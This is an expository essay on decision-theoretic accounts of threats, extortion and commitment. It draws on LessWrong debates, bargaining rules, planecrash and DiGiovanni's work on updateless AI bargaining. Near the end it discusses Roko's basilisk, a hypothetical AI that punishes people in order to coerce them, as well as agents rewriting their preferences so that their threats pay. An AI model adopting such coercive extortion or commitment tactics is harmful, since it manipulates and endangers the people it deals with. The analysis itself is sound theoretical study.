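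It also assumes that the agents don't know which side they will be on. In the standard case, an agent equally likely to be the extorter or the target breaks even on average if every target pays. If one target in a hundred refuses and suffers the harm, that refusal loses the two sides 10,050 together, so the agent's average loss is about 50 per threat. Baumann makes a related argument that an updateless agent able to extort might refrain, because beforehand it was equally likely to be a victim and its choice is strongly correlated with the choices of others. This resembles paying Omega, since the agent gives up a gain in its own branch for the sake of another branch. An agent that is powerful in every branch it cares about doesn't have this reason to refrain.

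The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* raised the same problem about power and doubted that the norms would protect everyone, since humans might not be advanced enough to be included or might already count as defectors because of how they treat animals. Another participant compared this exclusion to killing microbes with soap, which people do without breaking any norm they observe among themselves. Critch himself warns that norms are not laws of physics and that AI systems may neither discover nor obey them.

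Someone else asked why civilisations would settle on norms instead of merging all their values into a single utility function. Critch replied that merging leaves a civilisation open to exploitation, because the other party might have exaggerated its preferences beforehand to get a larger share. Each civilisation therefore needs norms about whether and how far to merge. A norm against extortion needs similar detail, since agents would have to agree, without being able to discuss it, on whether the norm covers the railway, the strikers and the dominant buyer. An agent that doesn't know how to classify a demand can't solve this problem by assuming that the others do.

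### Bargaining rules that ignore the button

A bargaining rule can avoid classifying demands by specifying how much each player should receive. The CoCo value, short for "cooperative-competitive", does this for players who can pay each other. Each player chooses a fallback in case talks fail, and they split the gains from cooperating equally. A player does best by choosing the fallback that maximises their own result minus the other's. Diffractor points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that this rewards inventing ways to hurt people. If someone acquires a harmful option that costs nothing to use, and the victim would pay $1,000 to avoid it, the victim pays them $500 under the rule. Bob would pay Alice 4,750 in Baumann's example.

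Diffractor proposed considering only fallbacks in which each player does what is best for itself given what the other does. There are usually many such fallbacks, and the proposal gives no way to choose among them. A reader also questioned the reasoning behind it, since an updateless agent may choose a harmful fallback because doing so gets it more. One therefore can't dismiss the threat just because the agent would regret it once talks had failed.

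In 2022 the same writer proposed the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. In the simplest case, one player acts and the other can only pay. The payer gives the first player just enough to leave them as well off as their own favourite action would. Alice's favourite action is to leave the button alone, so Bob pays nothing and both keep 10,000. More generally, giving players buttons that unconditionally destroy one another's utility doesn't change what anyone receives.

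A rule that doesn't reward destruction can also reward production very little. One reader imagined a baker who has already spent $1 on a loaf and can either hand it over or throw it away. Under this rule, the customer owes him only a cent. If they negotiate before he bakes, the customer owes $1.01, because the baker would otherwise keep his dollar. As with Parfit's driver, the result depends on the moment from which one measures.

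The protection against threats is incomplete too. When both players can act, one may be able to selectively spoil the other's moves that don't favour the spoiler. Such conditional threats still benefit the threatener, but the amount depends on how much the threatener stands to gain from them, not on how much they harm the other player. If a threat would leave one player 10 better off and the other 100 worse off, the other gives up about 10 to prevent it.

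The ROSE value also rewards a player who likes doing harm. Suppose pressing the button gave Alice a pleasure worth 200 instead of costing her 500. Pressing it would then be her favourite action and would leave her with 10,200, so Bob would owe her 200 for not pressing it.

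## Threateners who want to carry out the harm (since 2022)

If Alice enjoys the harm, she gets 200 under the ROSE value, and such threateners cause problems for most of the other criteria too. Larks described one in 2010, after another of Nesov's readers had suggested that the default is special because the other party would have to spend time, money or effort to do anything else. In Larks's example, a crazy person who enjoys blowing up cars tells an owner to hand over $10,000 or lose the car. Larks thought this was plainly blackmail, even though the man would prefer to blow up the car. Doing so would be no trouble to him, and he gives up a pleasure if he takes the money.

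A sincere threatener, like this man, would carry out the harm for its own sake if not paid. A strategic threatener would rather not carry it out, and makes the threat only to get paid. The extorter in the standard case is strategic, because inflicting the harm of 10,000 costs him 50. Suppose a sincere threatener also asks for 1,000 but gains 100 from inflicting the harm. A target then loses 10,000 if it is known to refuse and 1,000 if it is known to pay. An updateless agent that is sure it faces a sincere threatener therefore pays, as it would pay an extorter who threatens everyone.

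That gives strategic threateners a reason to make themselves sadistic, so that their threats look like offers. MBlume warned about this and sketched an answer without working it out in full. The argument is that threateners would change themselves only if they expected their target to respond to incentives, so the target can treat them as if they had never changed.

### What counts as a threat in dath ilan

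Yudkowsky returned to the problem in *planecrash*, a very long work of fiction he wrote on a role-play forum, mostly with a co-author known as lintamande. Its hero, Keltham, comes from dath ilan, a world whose people learn decision theory as children. He arrives in Golarion, a fantasy world with many gods, where some of the dead go to Hell. The story presents "threat" as a translation of a technical term in dath ilan's language, and readers have argued about what the term covers.

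According to the story, the only reason to make a threat is that you expect the other party to respond to it. Dath ilan's government therefore imposes only penalties that it would still have reason to impose after someone had broken the law. One reader contrasted exiling killers with crucifying people who don't pay their taxes. Exile makes sense for people who want to be safe from killers, even if the prospect of it deters nobody. Crucifixion makes sense only if it gets taxes paid, since the ruler gains nothing else from it.

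Another reader defined a threat as an act chosen because the other side dislikes it, so a builder who puts a road through someone's house because going around would be slightly worse is not threatening the owner. Someone objected that a program just does what its source code makes it do, so it is unclear what doing something "on purpose" means. The reply was to imagine that the victim had different preferences. The owner's dislike is the reason for the route if the builder would have gone around had the owner not minded, but not if he would have taken the same route anyway.

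This reading doesn't always give an agent the right advice. If Larks's man likes explosions, he would blow up the car of an owner who didn't mind, so he isn't making a threat, and the owner should pay. If he instead likes upsetting people, he would leave an indifferent owner's car alone. He chooses the harm because the owner disvalues it, so his demand counts as a threat. But he would still blow up the car of an owner who minded but was certain never to pay, so refusing doesn't protect it. The decision should depend on whether he would do the harm to someone who minds but won't pay. The story's wording, which refers to the victim's response, fits this test better.

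### Bandits and farmers

In another case from these discussions, bandits demand half of some farmers' wheat and say they will kill the farmers if they refuse. The bandits could get what they want by killing the farmers and taking everything. One forum member concluded that people from dath ilan would hand over the wheat, and understood Yudkowsky's view to be that the demand is not a threat.

Suppose the harvest is worth 100 to the bandits and they would lose 60 in a fight. Killing the farmers and taking the harvest brings them 40, accepting half the harvest brings 50, and going home brings nothing. They don't enjoy killing, but they would do it even if they had no chance of being paid off, so a refusal won't deter them any more than it would deter a sadist. If they would lose 110 in a fight, killing the farmers would leave them 10 worse off than going home, and the same demand would be a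 threat. A highwayman who says he will burn a merchant's silk unless he gets half of it is also making a threat, since he gains nothing by burning it. This doesn't make the bandits' demand fair. A writer on dath ilan's rules for negotiation conceded that taking things from people who can't fight back is credible but "certainly isn't nice".

Eli Tyre replied that this weakens the policy of not giving in to threats. Bandits who would never risk a fight now have a strong reason to pretend they would gladly kill the farmers. The farmers have to estimate whether the bandits are bluffing, and then either call the bluff or submit to what Tyre called a "demand-which-is-not-technically-a-threat". They can no longer follow the simple rule of refusing whenever someone credibly demands something and promises harm otherwise, because they must first find out what the bandits would do without the prospect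 of payment.

The highwayman can adapt in the same way. One reader of the story imagined him telling the merchant that the next stretch of desert is full of desperate people, that he has some influence with most of them, and that he can guarantee safe passage for a share of the silk. The merchant then has to work out how likely an attack is and how much of the danger comes from the highwayman himself.

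Unlike the car's owner, farmers can change the kind of threatener they face. If a wall raises the cost of a fight from 60 to 110, every band would rather go home than attack, and a policy of refusing will keep them away. But paying can also increase the number of bandits. Suppose each raid costs a band 45 in food and horses before any fighting starts. If farmers always refuse, a raid brings in 40 after the fight, which doesn't cover the 45. If farmers always pay, it brings in 50, which does. Bands then come only because farmers pay, even though each would really kill a farmer who refused. This can happen without anyone planning it, as it did with the photographers outside hotels.

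The forum member who expected people from dath ilan to hand over the wheat was reminded of ancient Greek customs of hospitality, which seem extraordinarily generous to modern readers. Such generosity might make sense if some other force kept the number of armed guests low. Someone replied that the customs usually applied between nobles, who could presumably have driven off bandits. But handing over the wheat might likewise make sense for the farmers if some other force kept the number of bandits low.

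### A lender who would rather have the house

In 2024 Mikhail Samin published a LessWrong post with a set of rules for responding to threats. One was to refuse any threat from a party whose payoffs are unknown. A commenter warned that people who tried to follow this rule might ignore demands such as "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". The commenter proposed that a demand isn't a threat if the party making it would be no worse off carrying out the stated consequence than if it had never made the demand. In the mortgage example, the lender is only promising to do what will be in its interest anyway.

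Suppose a borrower stops paying. Repossessing the house costs the lender 15,000, and the house will sell for 180,000, all of it owed to the lender. Repossession brings in 165,000, so the lender has a reason to do it even if it frightens no one. Samin made a similar point about rent. A landlord evicts a tenant who doesn't pay so that the rooms can be let to someone who will, so an agent that refuses threats still pays its rent.

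The result of the commenter's test depends on house prices, however. If the house would sell for only 10,000, the lender would lose 5,000 by repossessing it, and its only reason to do so would be to make this borrower or others pay. The demand would then be a threat, even though the contract hadn't changed. But if lenders can foresee which borrowers will stop paying when prices fall, they won't give a mortgage to an agent that plans to stop. Like Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent may therefore do better by paying.

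The commenter's use of "promise" has a counterpart in game theory. Another forum member quoted a textbook definition in which a threat commits someone to an act that would harm both sides. If an act would harm the target but benefit the other party, the target already expects it, so the other party doesn't need to commit to it. They can instead commit to refraining, even though acting would benefit them, and this is a promise. The forum member added that the target of such a promise benefits from hearing it. If a robber would rather shoot a man than leave without his belongings, he benefits from being able to hear her, because she would have shot a deaf man. If she would rather not shoot, being able to hear her hurts him, because she would probably leave a deaf man alone.

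A sincere threatener may have trouble convincing its target that it will spare those who pay. If shooting the man makes the robber less likely to be caught, she has the same reason to shoot him after he has handed everything over. Larks's man could also take the $10,000 and blow up the car anyway. If a sincere threatener keeps its word with probability k, then with the standard figures paying costs 1,000 + 10,000(1 − k) on average and refusing costs 10,000, so paying is better if k is above 0.1. Where both sides can predict each other, the threatener has a reason to be the kind of agent that keeps its word, since a target that foresees being cheated won't pay.

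### Where the wish to do harm came from

The commenter got a qualified yes. A party that acts in its own interest isn't making a threat, unless its preferences were shaped to influence the target. If an earlier version of the threatener, or another creator, did not want the harm but instilled the desire for it to extract payment, the demand is still a threat. Samin added the same condition to the rent case, where an agent pays only if it is sure that the landlord has not modified himself to make eviction look worthwhile. This condition on where preferences come from completes MBlume's 2010 answer.

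The discussion also covers people who make demands through others. One participant pointed out that companies often employ customer service staff who have no authority to negotiate and who keep their jobs by sending callers away with nothing. Another replied that the relevant agent is whoever sent the messenger and benefits if the target gives in.

Yudkowsky had already built a plot around the condition. Keltham finds Hell so terrible that he would rather destroy the world than leave it as it is. He sets out to gain the power to destroy it, so that the gods must either negotiate with him or let him go ahead. They don't yield to extortion, but they will compromise with someone who honestly prefers destruction to the status quo. They have ways of checking, so Keltham must convince them that he is sincere.

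In the part of the story titled *the meeting of their minds*, Keltham recalls his pain at the prospect of killing everyone he had met in Golarion. He never tried to switch it off. If destroying the world had hurt him less, he would have been willing to do it in more circumstances. Pharasma, the goddess whose creation he may destroy, might then have seen a self-modification by someone "planning to extort Her". He even considered that his original self might have flinched at the last moment, and might secretly have expected her to yield to a tougher version of him. He is no longer in pain by this scene, because he has learned to think about the plan without triggering the emotions. But he means to feel them again when he makes his final decision, and he limits how far he repairs his damaged mind.

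The passage explains why a change of preferences looks suspicious. A coherent agent almost never has a reason to alter what it wants. Even if it expects to act the same way afterward, in some possible worlds its new wishes would lead it to do something different, and by its present wishes that is a loss. The rewritten extorter shows how such a loss can be worth accepting. He originally loses 50 by inflicting the harm, so if he makes himself enjoy it, his original self loses 50 on every target that refuses. If a fraction p of targets pay, the change is worth

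1,000p − 50(1 − p)

per target by his original standards. This is positive if p is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. Unless he expects some targets to pay, he has nothing to gain by the change.

People are less coherent than this, and Keltham considers that they may want to do less harm simply because doing harm is unpleasant. An agent that treated every change of preference as extortion would refuse some people who had changed for innocent reasons and who would still do the harm. Motives can also be mixed, as Keltham fears his own might be.

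The gods in *planecrash* extend the condition to third parties. Nethys, a god who can see other versions of the world, wants Keltham to succeed but doesn't himself prefer destruction. If Keltham won only because of Nethys's help, the other gods would consider Keltham's demands a threat from Nethys and refuse to negotiate. Nethys therefore removes an obstacle only after Keltham has shown he could overcome it alone. Otherwise, Nethys does things that all the major gods will approve of in hindsight, such as limiting the damage.

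To apply the condition on origins outside the story, a target must know whether the threatener would do the harm without any prospect of payment, whether anyone changed the threatener's preferences, and whether they did so because they expected targets to pay. The gods in *planecrash* can check these things, and Keltham goes to great lengths to keep his history clear. A reader remarked that these gods seem finely tuned to make Yudkowsky's decision theory important, so success in the story is weak evidence that the approach would work elsewhere. The farmers first meet the bandits when the demand arrives, so they can't look into the bandits' past.

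The condition also doesn't cover preferences that someone keeps because they bring in money. Suppose Larks's man was born with his taste for explosions and could lose it with a week of treatment, but puts off the treatment as long as owners pay him. Nobody shaped him to extract payment, so under the condition an owner should pay him. Yet if he could foresee that owners would refuse, he might take the treatment.

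### A mixture of sincere and strategic threateners

An agent that can't tell sincere threateners from strategic ones needs a single policy for both. Suppose all its potential threateners predict its policy perfectly, and a share s of them are sincere. If the agent pays everyone, they all make the standard demand, and it loses 1,000 to each. If it refuses everyone, the strategic threateners leave it alone and the sincere ones carry out the harm, so it loses an average of 10,000 × s per potential threatener. Refusing everyone is better if s is below 0.1.

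The table gives the average loss per potential threatener. The last column shows the loss for an agent that can tell the two types apart, if sincere threateners keep their word.

| Share who are sincere | Pay everyone | Refuse everyone | Pay only the sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 5 percent | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
| 10 percent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 20 percent | 1,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

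In general, paying everyone is the better policy when the share of sincere threateners exceeds the demand divided by the harm, so even a tiny share is enough with stakes like those of Schwarz's $1 blackmailer.

The agent can't estimate s by counting the demands it receives. If it refuses everyone, only sincere threateners will send it demands, and even they may carry out the harm without asking first. When such an agent receives a demand, it knows it will lose 10,000 by refusing. But if s is 5 percent, refusing is still the better policy, because strategic threateners would send the same demand to an agent that paid. The presence of sincere threateners changes refusing a perfect predictor from an all-upside case, in Demski's sense, to a mixed-upside case like the mugging, because the agent takes a large loss in one branch for the sake of others. Someone who would keep the $100 when Omega's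 coin lands tails may also want to pay here.

Telling the types apart is worth a lot. With 5 percent sincere, it reduces the loss from 500 to 50. But Tyre's objection applies as soon as the agent starts paying those who seem sincere. If a fraction f of the strategic threateners can pass as sincere, the agent loses

1,000[s + (1 − s)f]

on average. This is better than refusing everyone only if f is below 9s/(1 − s), which is about 47 percent when s is 5 percent, and about 9 percent when s is 1 percent. So when sincere threateners are rare, the agent needs to be very good at spotting impostors before it is worth trying.

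An extorter who rewrites himself is a harder problem than an impostor, because even a perfect reading of his present wishes won't expose him. Suppose 5 percent of potential threateners are sincere from the start, and all the others would rewrite themselves if it were profitable. The result depends on whether they consider this particular agent's policy before rewriting themselves.

| Policy | They foresee this agent's policy first | They rewrite themselves whatever this agent does |
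|---|---|---|
| Pay every sincere threatener | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refuse everyone | 500 | 10,000 |
| Pay only those sincere from the start | 50 | 9,550 |

If extorters foresee the agent's policy, following the condition on origins is by far the best option. Extorters who know that acquiring a desire to harm won't get them paid don't acquire it, so the agent pays only the 5 percent who had it originally. If extorters rewrite themselves regardless, following the condition is nearly as bad as refusing everyone, because the other 95 percent now also want to harm the agent and will do so.

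Samin's version of the condition covers the right-hand column too. He holds that an agent should refuse a threatener that changed itself because it expected some agents to give in, even if it never tried to predict this kind of agent in particular. An agent that follows this rule alone loses a lot by it. The rule makes sense if enough others follow it. The extorter gains by rewriting himself if more than one target in 21 will pay, so over 95 percent of targets would have to refuse. If even a tenth of them paid, some extorters would still turn themselves into sadists. Agents that reason alike might reach the required level of refusal together.

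An agent that can tell a threatener is sincere, but not how it came to want the harm, is in the same position as the listener who can't tell why a neighbour came to love music. With the standard figures, refusing is better only if more than 90 percent of the sincere threateners the agent would meet if its policy were to pay would have stayed harmless had they foreseen a refusal. A suspicion that the threatener came to want the harm in order to get the money isn't enough to justify refusing.

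### How the earlier criteria divide

Three hypothetical threateners show how most of the criteria differ. Each asks for 1,000 and would cause a loss of 10,000 if not paid. The first has always liked explosions and blows up any car he passes. The second has always enjoyed hurting people, but only if he has studied them closely enough to know what they care about, so he harms only those he has modeled. The third was a strategic extorter who rewrote himself to enjoy the harm because he predicted that the target would then pay.

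| Criterion | Harms anyone he passes | Harms only people he has modeled | Rewrote himself to be paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides gain compared with no dealings | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Worse off than if he had never modeled the target | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| He plans the harm only to be paid, going by his present wishes | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| A reputation for paying helps, among threateners as they are now | Pay | Pay | Pay |
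| Comparison of whole policies | Pay | Pay | Refuse |

All three demands count as trades under the surplus test if "no dealings" means that the threatener does as he pleases. A threatener who gains 100 from the harm is 900 better off if he takes the money instead, and the target is 9,000 better off. "No dealings" could instead mean that the two had never met, but that is closer to the comparison in the second row.

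By that comparison, the target wrongly refuses to pay the man who studies his victims. The target would have lost nothing if he had never modeled it, so paying leaves it 1,000 worse off. But refusing doesn't stop him from modeling it. This mistake is especially likely in acausal cases, because a distant party that wants to hurt someone it can never reach must first work out what that person cares about. In Critch's example of two civilisations, one that enjoyed distressing the other would have to know that the other cared about animals before it could make animals suffer to distress it.

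The motive and reputation tests give the wrong answer only in the last column, and applying them to an earlier time corrects this. Before the extorter rewrote himself, he wanted to do harm only to get paid, and a reputation for refusing would have kept him from acquiring a desire to do harm for its own sake. Applied at that point, both tests recommend refusing him and paying the other two. Elhauge's definition of a contrived threat gives the same answer without any change.

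Starting earlier doesn't help if the extorter rewrote himself with other targets in mind. His demand is still contrived in Elhauge's sense, since he would have stayed harmless if threats had been impossible, and it fails Samin's condition on origins. But this target's reputation for refusing would not have stopped him from rewriting himself. The target should therefore give in according to both the reputation test and the comparison of policies, unless its choice is correlated with those of the targets he was counting on.

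## Whether refusing is itself a threat (since 2023)

An agent that announces it will never pay is trying to change what extorters do, much as they try to change what it does. A reader of *planecrash* asked whether "I will ignore all threats" is itself a threat, since the speaker commits to acting against their own interest to make others treat them better. The reader asked the same about "I will reject any offer below 50 percent" in the ultimatum game.

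A commitment to refuse meets the textbook definition of a threat, because refusing the standard demand leaves both sides worse off than paying it. It is also a threat under Yudkowsky's definition, which depends on whether an act would still make sense if the other side didn't respond to it. Nobody would choose to lose an extra 9,000 unless a policy of refusing deterred extorters.

The bargaining rule that children learn in dath ilan also meets the textbook definition of a threat. Suppose Alis and Bohob have done equal work to gain something worth 10, and Alis proposes to keep 6. Bohob accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so Alis expects slightly less than the 5 she would get from an equal split. Whenever he rejects, she loses 6 and he loses 4. One participant guessed that Yudkowsky was using a definition under which fair conduct never counts as a threat. Another pointed out that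 by the textbook definition, anyone who sets conditions for a mutually beneficial trade is threatening the other side.

### What a better reasoner would do

*planecrash* calls it foolish to build a civilisation that would stop working if its people became more rational. Drawing on this, a reader interpreted a "threat" in the story as an attempt to get more than well-coordinated rational parties would get, by making sure that others get less. Someone who rejects offers below half still lets the other player have half, the best that both can get on average, and ignoring threats still lets both sides reach the result they would have coordinated on.

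This definition works for the ultimatum game if the two players are interchangeable. It works less well for extortion, where a payment only moves money from one side to the other. Neither outcome, a payment or no demand at all, is better for both sides, so one also has to assume that rational parties would coordinate on the outcome without a demand. That assumption is a baseline, which the definition was supposed to replace.

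One could define a threat more simply as anything that would stop working if its target reasoned better. An extorter's demand fits this definition if better reasoning leads targets to refuse. But refusing doesn't work against an extorter who committed to the threat without considering how the target would respond, and better reasoning might lead a target that knows this to give in. So we can't use the definition to tell which side is making the threat until we know how a good reasoner would respond. The reader who proposed this definition as a guide was cautious about it and doubted that anyone has the mathematics to make the distinction precise.

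Moral judgment doesn't separate the cases either. Another reader compared a robber who threatens to blow up a bank unless he gets money with a bank that has a policy of blowing itself up if anyone robs it. People may call the bank's policy deterrence because they disapprove of robbery, but decision theory is supposed to work whatever the parties want. One forum member more or less accepted that refusing is a threat and objected to incentives in general, because even welcome ones involve arranging the world in advance so that another party will do what one wants. This person wanted agents to consider what a respectful negotiation would have produced, but could not state the idea formally.

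A participant in the *planecrash* discussion suggested that a refuser might not be threatening anybody if they had altered their own mind beforehand so that accepting less than half would be painful. They would then only be informing the other player of that fact. But someone else could have altered their mind to reject anything less than nine tenths, and two such people would get nothing from each other. The participant concluded that if both sides settle their psychology well before they meet, they are in effect choosing their commitments simultaneously.

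### Who commits first

LessWrong users had argued about the order of commitments in 2010, in the comments on Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation*. The post sets out a model by Yudkowsky, using an earlier version of the Baron and Countess example. Publishing their affair would leave each of them 100 worse off, and the Countess can pay the Baron 10 to keep quiet. The Baron considers four tactics and assumes that she will treat his choice as fixed.

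| The Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't | Her best reply | Baron, Countess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Publishes | Stays silent | Doesn't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Publishes | Publishes | Doesn't pay | −100, −100 |
| Not a word | Stays silent | Stays silent | Doesn't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | Stays silent | Publishes | Pays | +10, −10 |

He chooses blackmail. Since the Countess pays, he never has to publish, so it doesn't matter how much publishing would hurt him. Armstrong adds that he could just as well threaten to burn down his own palace, provided he could commit to it.

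The Baron wins because he considers how the Countess's reply depends on his tactic, while she takes his tactic as given. Yudkowsky called this position a "superior epistemic vantage". Two parties can't hold it over each other, because each would have to be right that the other takes its choice as given. Armstrong at first concluded that the Countess could not escape. Yudkowsky objected that the model shows only that a Countess designed this way is open to blackmail, and that she might decide not to pay, whatever the Baron does. Her brother the Archduke can also protect her, if he holds the same advantage over the Baron, by making his own threat to shoot the Baron for blackmailing her.

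The commenter FAWS asked what would stop the Countess from having committed in advance never to respond to blackmail. Someone replied that whoever commits first wins, because her commitment doesn't help her once she expects the Baron to publish anyway. Someone else denied that there is any "first". On this view, an agent's source code already determines what it will do, and a so-called precommitment only reveals this to others.

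The argument then turned to counterfactual mugging. FAWS felt already committed to paying Omega, and thought it would make no difference if Omega had tossed the coin a thousand years earlier. The critic asked how this fitted with the idea that the earlier commitment wins, since the toss was in a sense a much earlier commitment to demand the money. FAWS answered that the relevant time is when an agent learns of the other side's commitment, because making an exception starts to look rational then. An agent that adopts a general policy before it hears of any particular demand has no exception to make.

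FAWS thought the Countess should give in only to blackmailers who would blackmail even a committed refuser, unless someone had made them that way to exploit this exception. This rule anticipates Samin's condition on where a threatener's preferences come from, but it doesn't settle whether the Countess or the Baron wins, because his general policy may be as old as hers.

### The commitment game

Suppose that the extorter and the target choose their policies without seeing each other's choice. The extorter can commit to demanding 1,000 and inflicting the harm on anyone who refuses. Otherwise he looks at the target's policy first and makes the demand only if the target would pay. The target can commit to refusing or leave itself free to pay. In the standard case, the payoffs are as follows, with the extorter's first:

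| | Target commits to refusing | Target stays free to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Extorter commits without looking | −50, −10,000 | +1,000, −1,000 |
| Extorter looks first | 0, 0 | +1,000, −1,000 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither party would gain by changing only its own. In one equilibrium, the extorter looks first and the target has committed to refusing, so there is no demand. Committing without looking would cost the extorter 50, and staying free to pay would cost the target 1,000. In the other, the extorter commits without looking and the target pays. Refusing would cost the target another 9,000, and the extorter would get his 1,000 whether he looked or not. (He can also commit only some of the time. The target still pays as long as the chance of a commitment is at least one in ten.)

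The updateless argument for refusing assumes that the extorter's choice depends on the target's policy, which leads to the first equilibrium. An extorter would prefer the second, where the target's choice depends on his. Each party wants the other to adapt, and if neither does, the extorter loses 50 and the target loses 10,000.

Either commitment helps only if the other party responds to it. In the table, the extorter never does better by committing without looking, so he gains from doing so only if the target learns of or predicts his commitment and gives in. Likewise, a commitment to refuse helps only against an extorter who looks. Refusing is better only if the chance that the extorter has committed without looking is below one tenth, the same threshold as for sincere threateners.

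The target is worse off if an extorter can make a credible threat only by committing beforehand. An uncommitted extorter then leaves everyone alone, and the lower right cell becomes 0, 0. There is still an equilibrium without a demand, but it is fragile. The target gains nothing by committing to refuse if the extorter stays uncommitted, and loses 9,000 by doing so if the extorter commits. The extorter risks only 50 to gain 1,000, so he should commit unless he thinks the probability that the target will refuse is more than 20/21, or about 95 percent.

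Another LessWrong thread describes a hypothetical in which newly elected mayors are hypnotised on camera so that they can never give in to blackmail. Before one mayor can do this, a crime boss sends a video of his own hypnosis, which compels him to blackmail even a mayor who can't give in. A respondent recast the two as programs that read each other's code. If one program always blackmails and the other chooses its best reply after reading that code, the second gives in. If the potential victim always refuses and the blackmailer chooses its best reply, the blackmailer makes no threat. If one always blackmails and the other always refuses, the threat is made and refused. If each runs the other before deciding, neither finishes.

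The respondent considered the two commitments logically symmetric, because it is arbitrary which output of a program stands for "blackmail". Any general proof that targets can protect themselves would then also prove that blackmailers can get past the protection. This is right about who reads whom, but swapping the labels doesn't swap the payoffs. If neither side gives in, the target loses 200 times as much as the extorter, which favours the extorter. But a commitment to refuse loses nothing where nobody makes demands, while a commitment to threaten everyone loses 50 on every refuser. When someone on the forum proposed blackmailing people regardless of how they would respond, the answer was that this is self-defeating, because it includes people on whom blackmail doesn't work. That answer is sound where nearly everyone refuses, but with the standard figures such an extorter, like the one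 who rewrites himself, still makes a profit if more than one target in 21 pays.

### Updateless agents playing Chicken

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that making both parties updateless does not solve this problem. He compares advanced AI systems that bargain with one another to players of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

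An updateless agent can avoid committing hastily, before it has thought of some fair division, because it can reflect for as long as it likes and then do what it would have wanted to commit to. But it also avoids acting on information that would weaken its bargaining position, including the other side's demand. If both agents ignore each other's demands, they are back to choosing at the same time. In a game of Chicken, each then has a reason to drive straight to the extent that, before learning anything, it expected the other to swerve. The two may also start from different priors, so each may expect the other to swerve.

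A common proposal is to demand a fair share and reject unfair offers more often the more unfair they are. DiGiovanni replies that this prevents conflict only if nearly all capable agents do the same, or if the others choose their policies in response. He trusts neither assumption. Agents that accept the same decision theory may still model a situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. And an agent that won't adapt its policy to the other party's can't be confident that the other party will adapt instead. He still expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, because more counterparts will accept fair demands than greedy ones.

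Players benefit from reading each other's code in some games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it. DiGiovanni points out that even a causal agent can do this, since the programs actually read each other. The approach works because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But in bargaining, the parties disagree about which of several good outcomes to aim for. Extortion has the same difficulty, since the target wants to be left alone and the extorter wants the 1,000.

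Yudkowsky had also proposed a way to limit the damage when two parties disagree about what is fair. Each offers compromises that get progressively worse for both, until both accept one. DiGiovanni imagines an AI called Friendly that wants to use this procedure with Clippy. Clippy may decline, because Friendly has a reason to demand more once it knows that it will lose less from a disagreement. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but it would then have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had declined.

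One reader objected that an agent can have good reason to make a modest demand even if its choice is not tied to the other party's. It might read the other's code and see that a high demand would fail, or have evidence that most agents accept only roughly fair splits. DiGiovanni answered that the same reasoning supports committing to a high demand in the hope that others will see it and lower theirs. This answers the first half of the objection, because reading code doesn't determine which agent concedes. The second half is harder to dismiss. If almost everyone is known to refuse, a greedy commitment is a bad bet for anyone with accurate beliefs. In the extortion case, though, "almost everyone" means about 95 percent when the extorter has to commit beforehand.

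The same reader thought the post contradicted itself. Elsewhere it argues that causal agents can do as well as functional agents by committing to act like them, so the reader expected agents that had made this commitment to bargain without trouble. DiGiovanni replied that such a commitment helps when others can see it and respond, but it doesn't make a counterpart who hasn't seen it choose a fair demand. Another reader asked why people should not leave these problems to the AI systems, which ought to be good at them. DiGiovanni answered that early systems may face such decisions before they are good at them, and that their makers may already have built in bad commitments.

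A commenter on Samin's rules applied the argument directly to threats, saying that targets and threateners have the same reason to adopt a policy that doesn't depend on the other side's. Cooperation between targets might break the symmetry in favour of refusing, but the commenter thought that other things might break it the other way, such as how little the threatener loses in the standard case when a threat fails.

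### Stones and boulders

Samin considered an opponent that, like a stone with "threat" written on it, does the same thing whatever its target does. His answer is to give in with a probability low enough that such threats are unprofitable on average. With the standard figures, the target would give in slightly less than once in 21 times, and if a stone threatened it anyway, the target would lose about 9,570 on average.

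A commenter found it odd to resist something that can't respond. A driver swerves to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car, the commenter argued, and would also swerve for an animal too dim to predict what drivers do. Samin agreed about natural boulders, but not about boulders that fail his condition on origins. The commenter worried, much as benelliott had in 2010, that this distinction gives agents a reason to pass themselves off as part of nature, or to stop modeling others in any detail. The commenter also asked whether anyone could state the theory precisely enough to derive these outcomes mathematically. Someone recalled hearing Yudkowsky call this an open problem.

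### Whether the target has to look

An extorter who sends a letter can make sure the target knows about his commitment. In acausal extortion, the target learns of it only by modeling the extorter, so the extorter gains nothing by committing if the target doesn't model him. One forum member made a similar point about commitments in general, describing them as computations that matter only to the extent that something in the world responds to them. One can defeat a commitment by denying it influence. If some agents commit to enforcing blackmail and others commit to ignoring it, the result may depend on which group is more powerful.

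More recently, LessWrong users have discussed whether a person can always refuse in this way. Their discussions concern Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical future AI that punishes people who foresaw it but did not help create it. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that the usual reasons for thinking acausal extortion fails against humans are inconclusive. In a related thread, someone replied that people choose whether it works, because acting on such thoughts is what creates the incentive to extort them. The person who started the thread asked whether that choice is always available, and admitted that they might give in if the punishment were bad enough.

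Another respondent's answer doesn't depend on willpower. The AI would most like people to believe in the punishment without having to inflict it. It has a reason to inflict it only if people's choices depend on whether it really would, and nobody can model a superintelligence well enough to tell a real commitment from a pretence. In the standard case, an extorter saves 50 by not carrying out the harm if the target would behave the same whether or not the threat was real. Such a target can still lose 1,000 by paying, but it has nothing to fear from refusing a strategic extorter who knows the target can't tell a real threat from a bluff.

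Others argued that a person can't know what an extorter would want. Two possible AIs might hate each other, and each would punish anyone who had helped the other. The person who started the thread thought the simple version more likely than its opposite, so the two would not cancel out. Another respondent reasoned that extortion is unprofitable because few people spend much time working out who might extort them and then devote resources to obeying. This respondent conceded that the argument doesn't show extortion would fail against someone determined to be a target.

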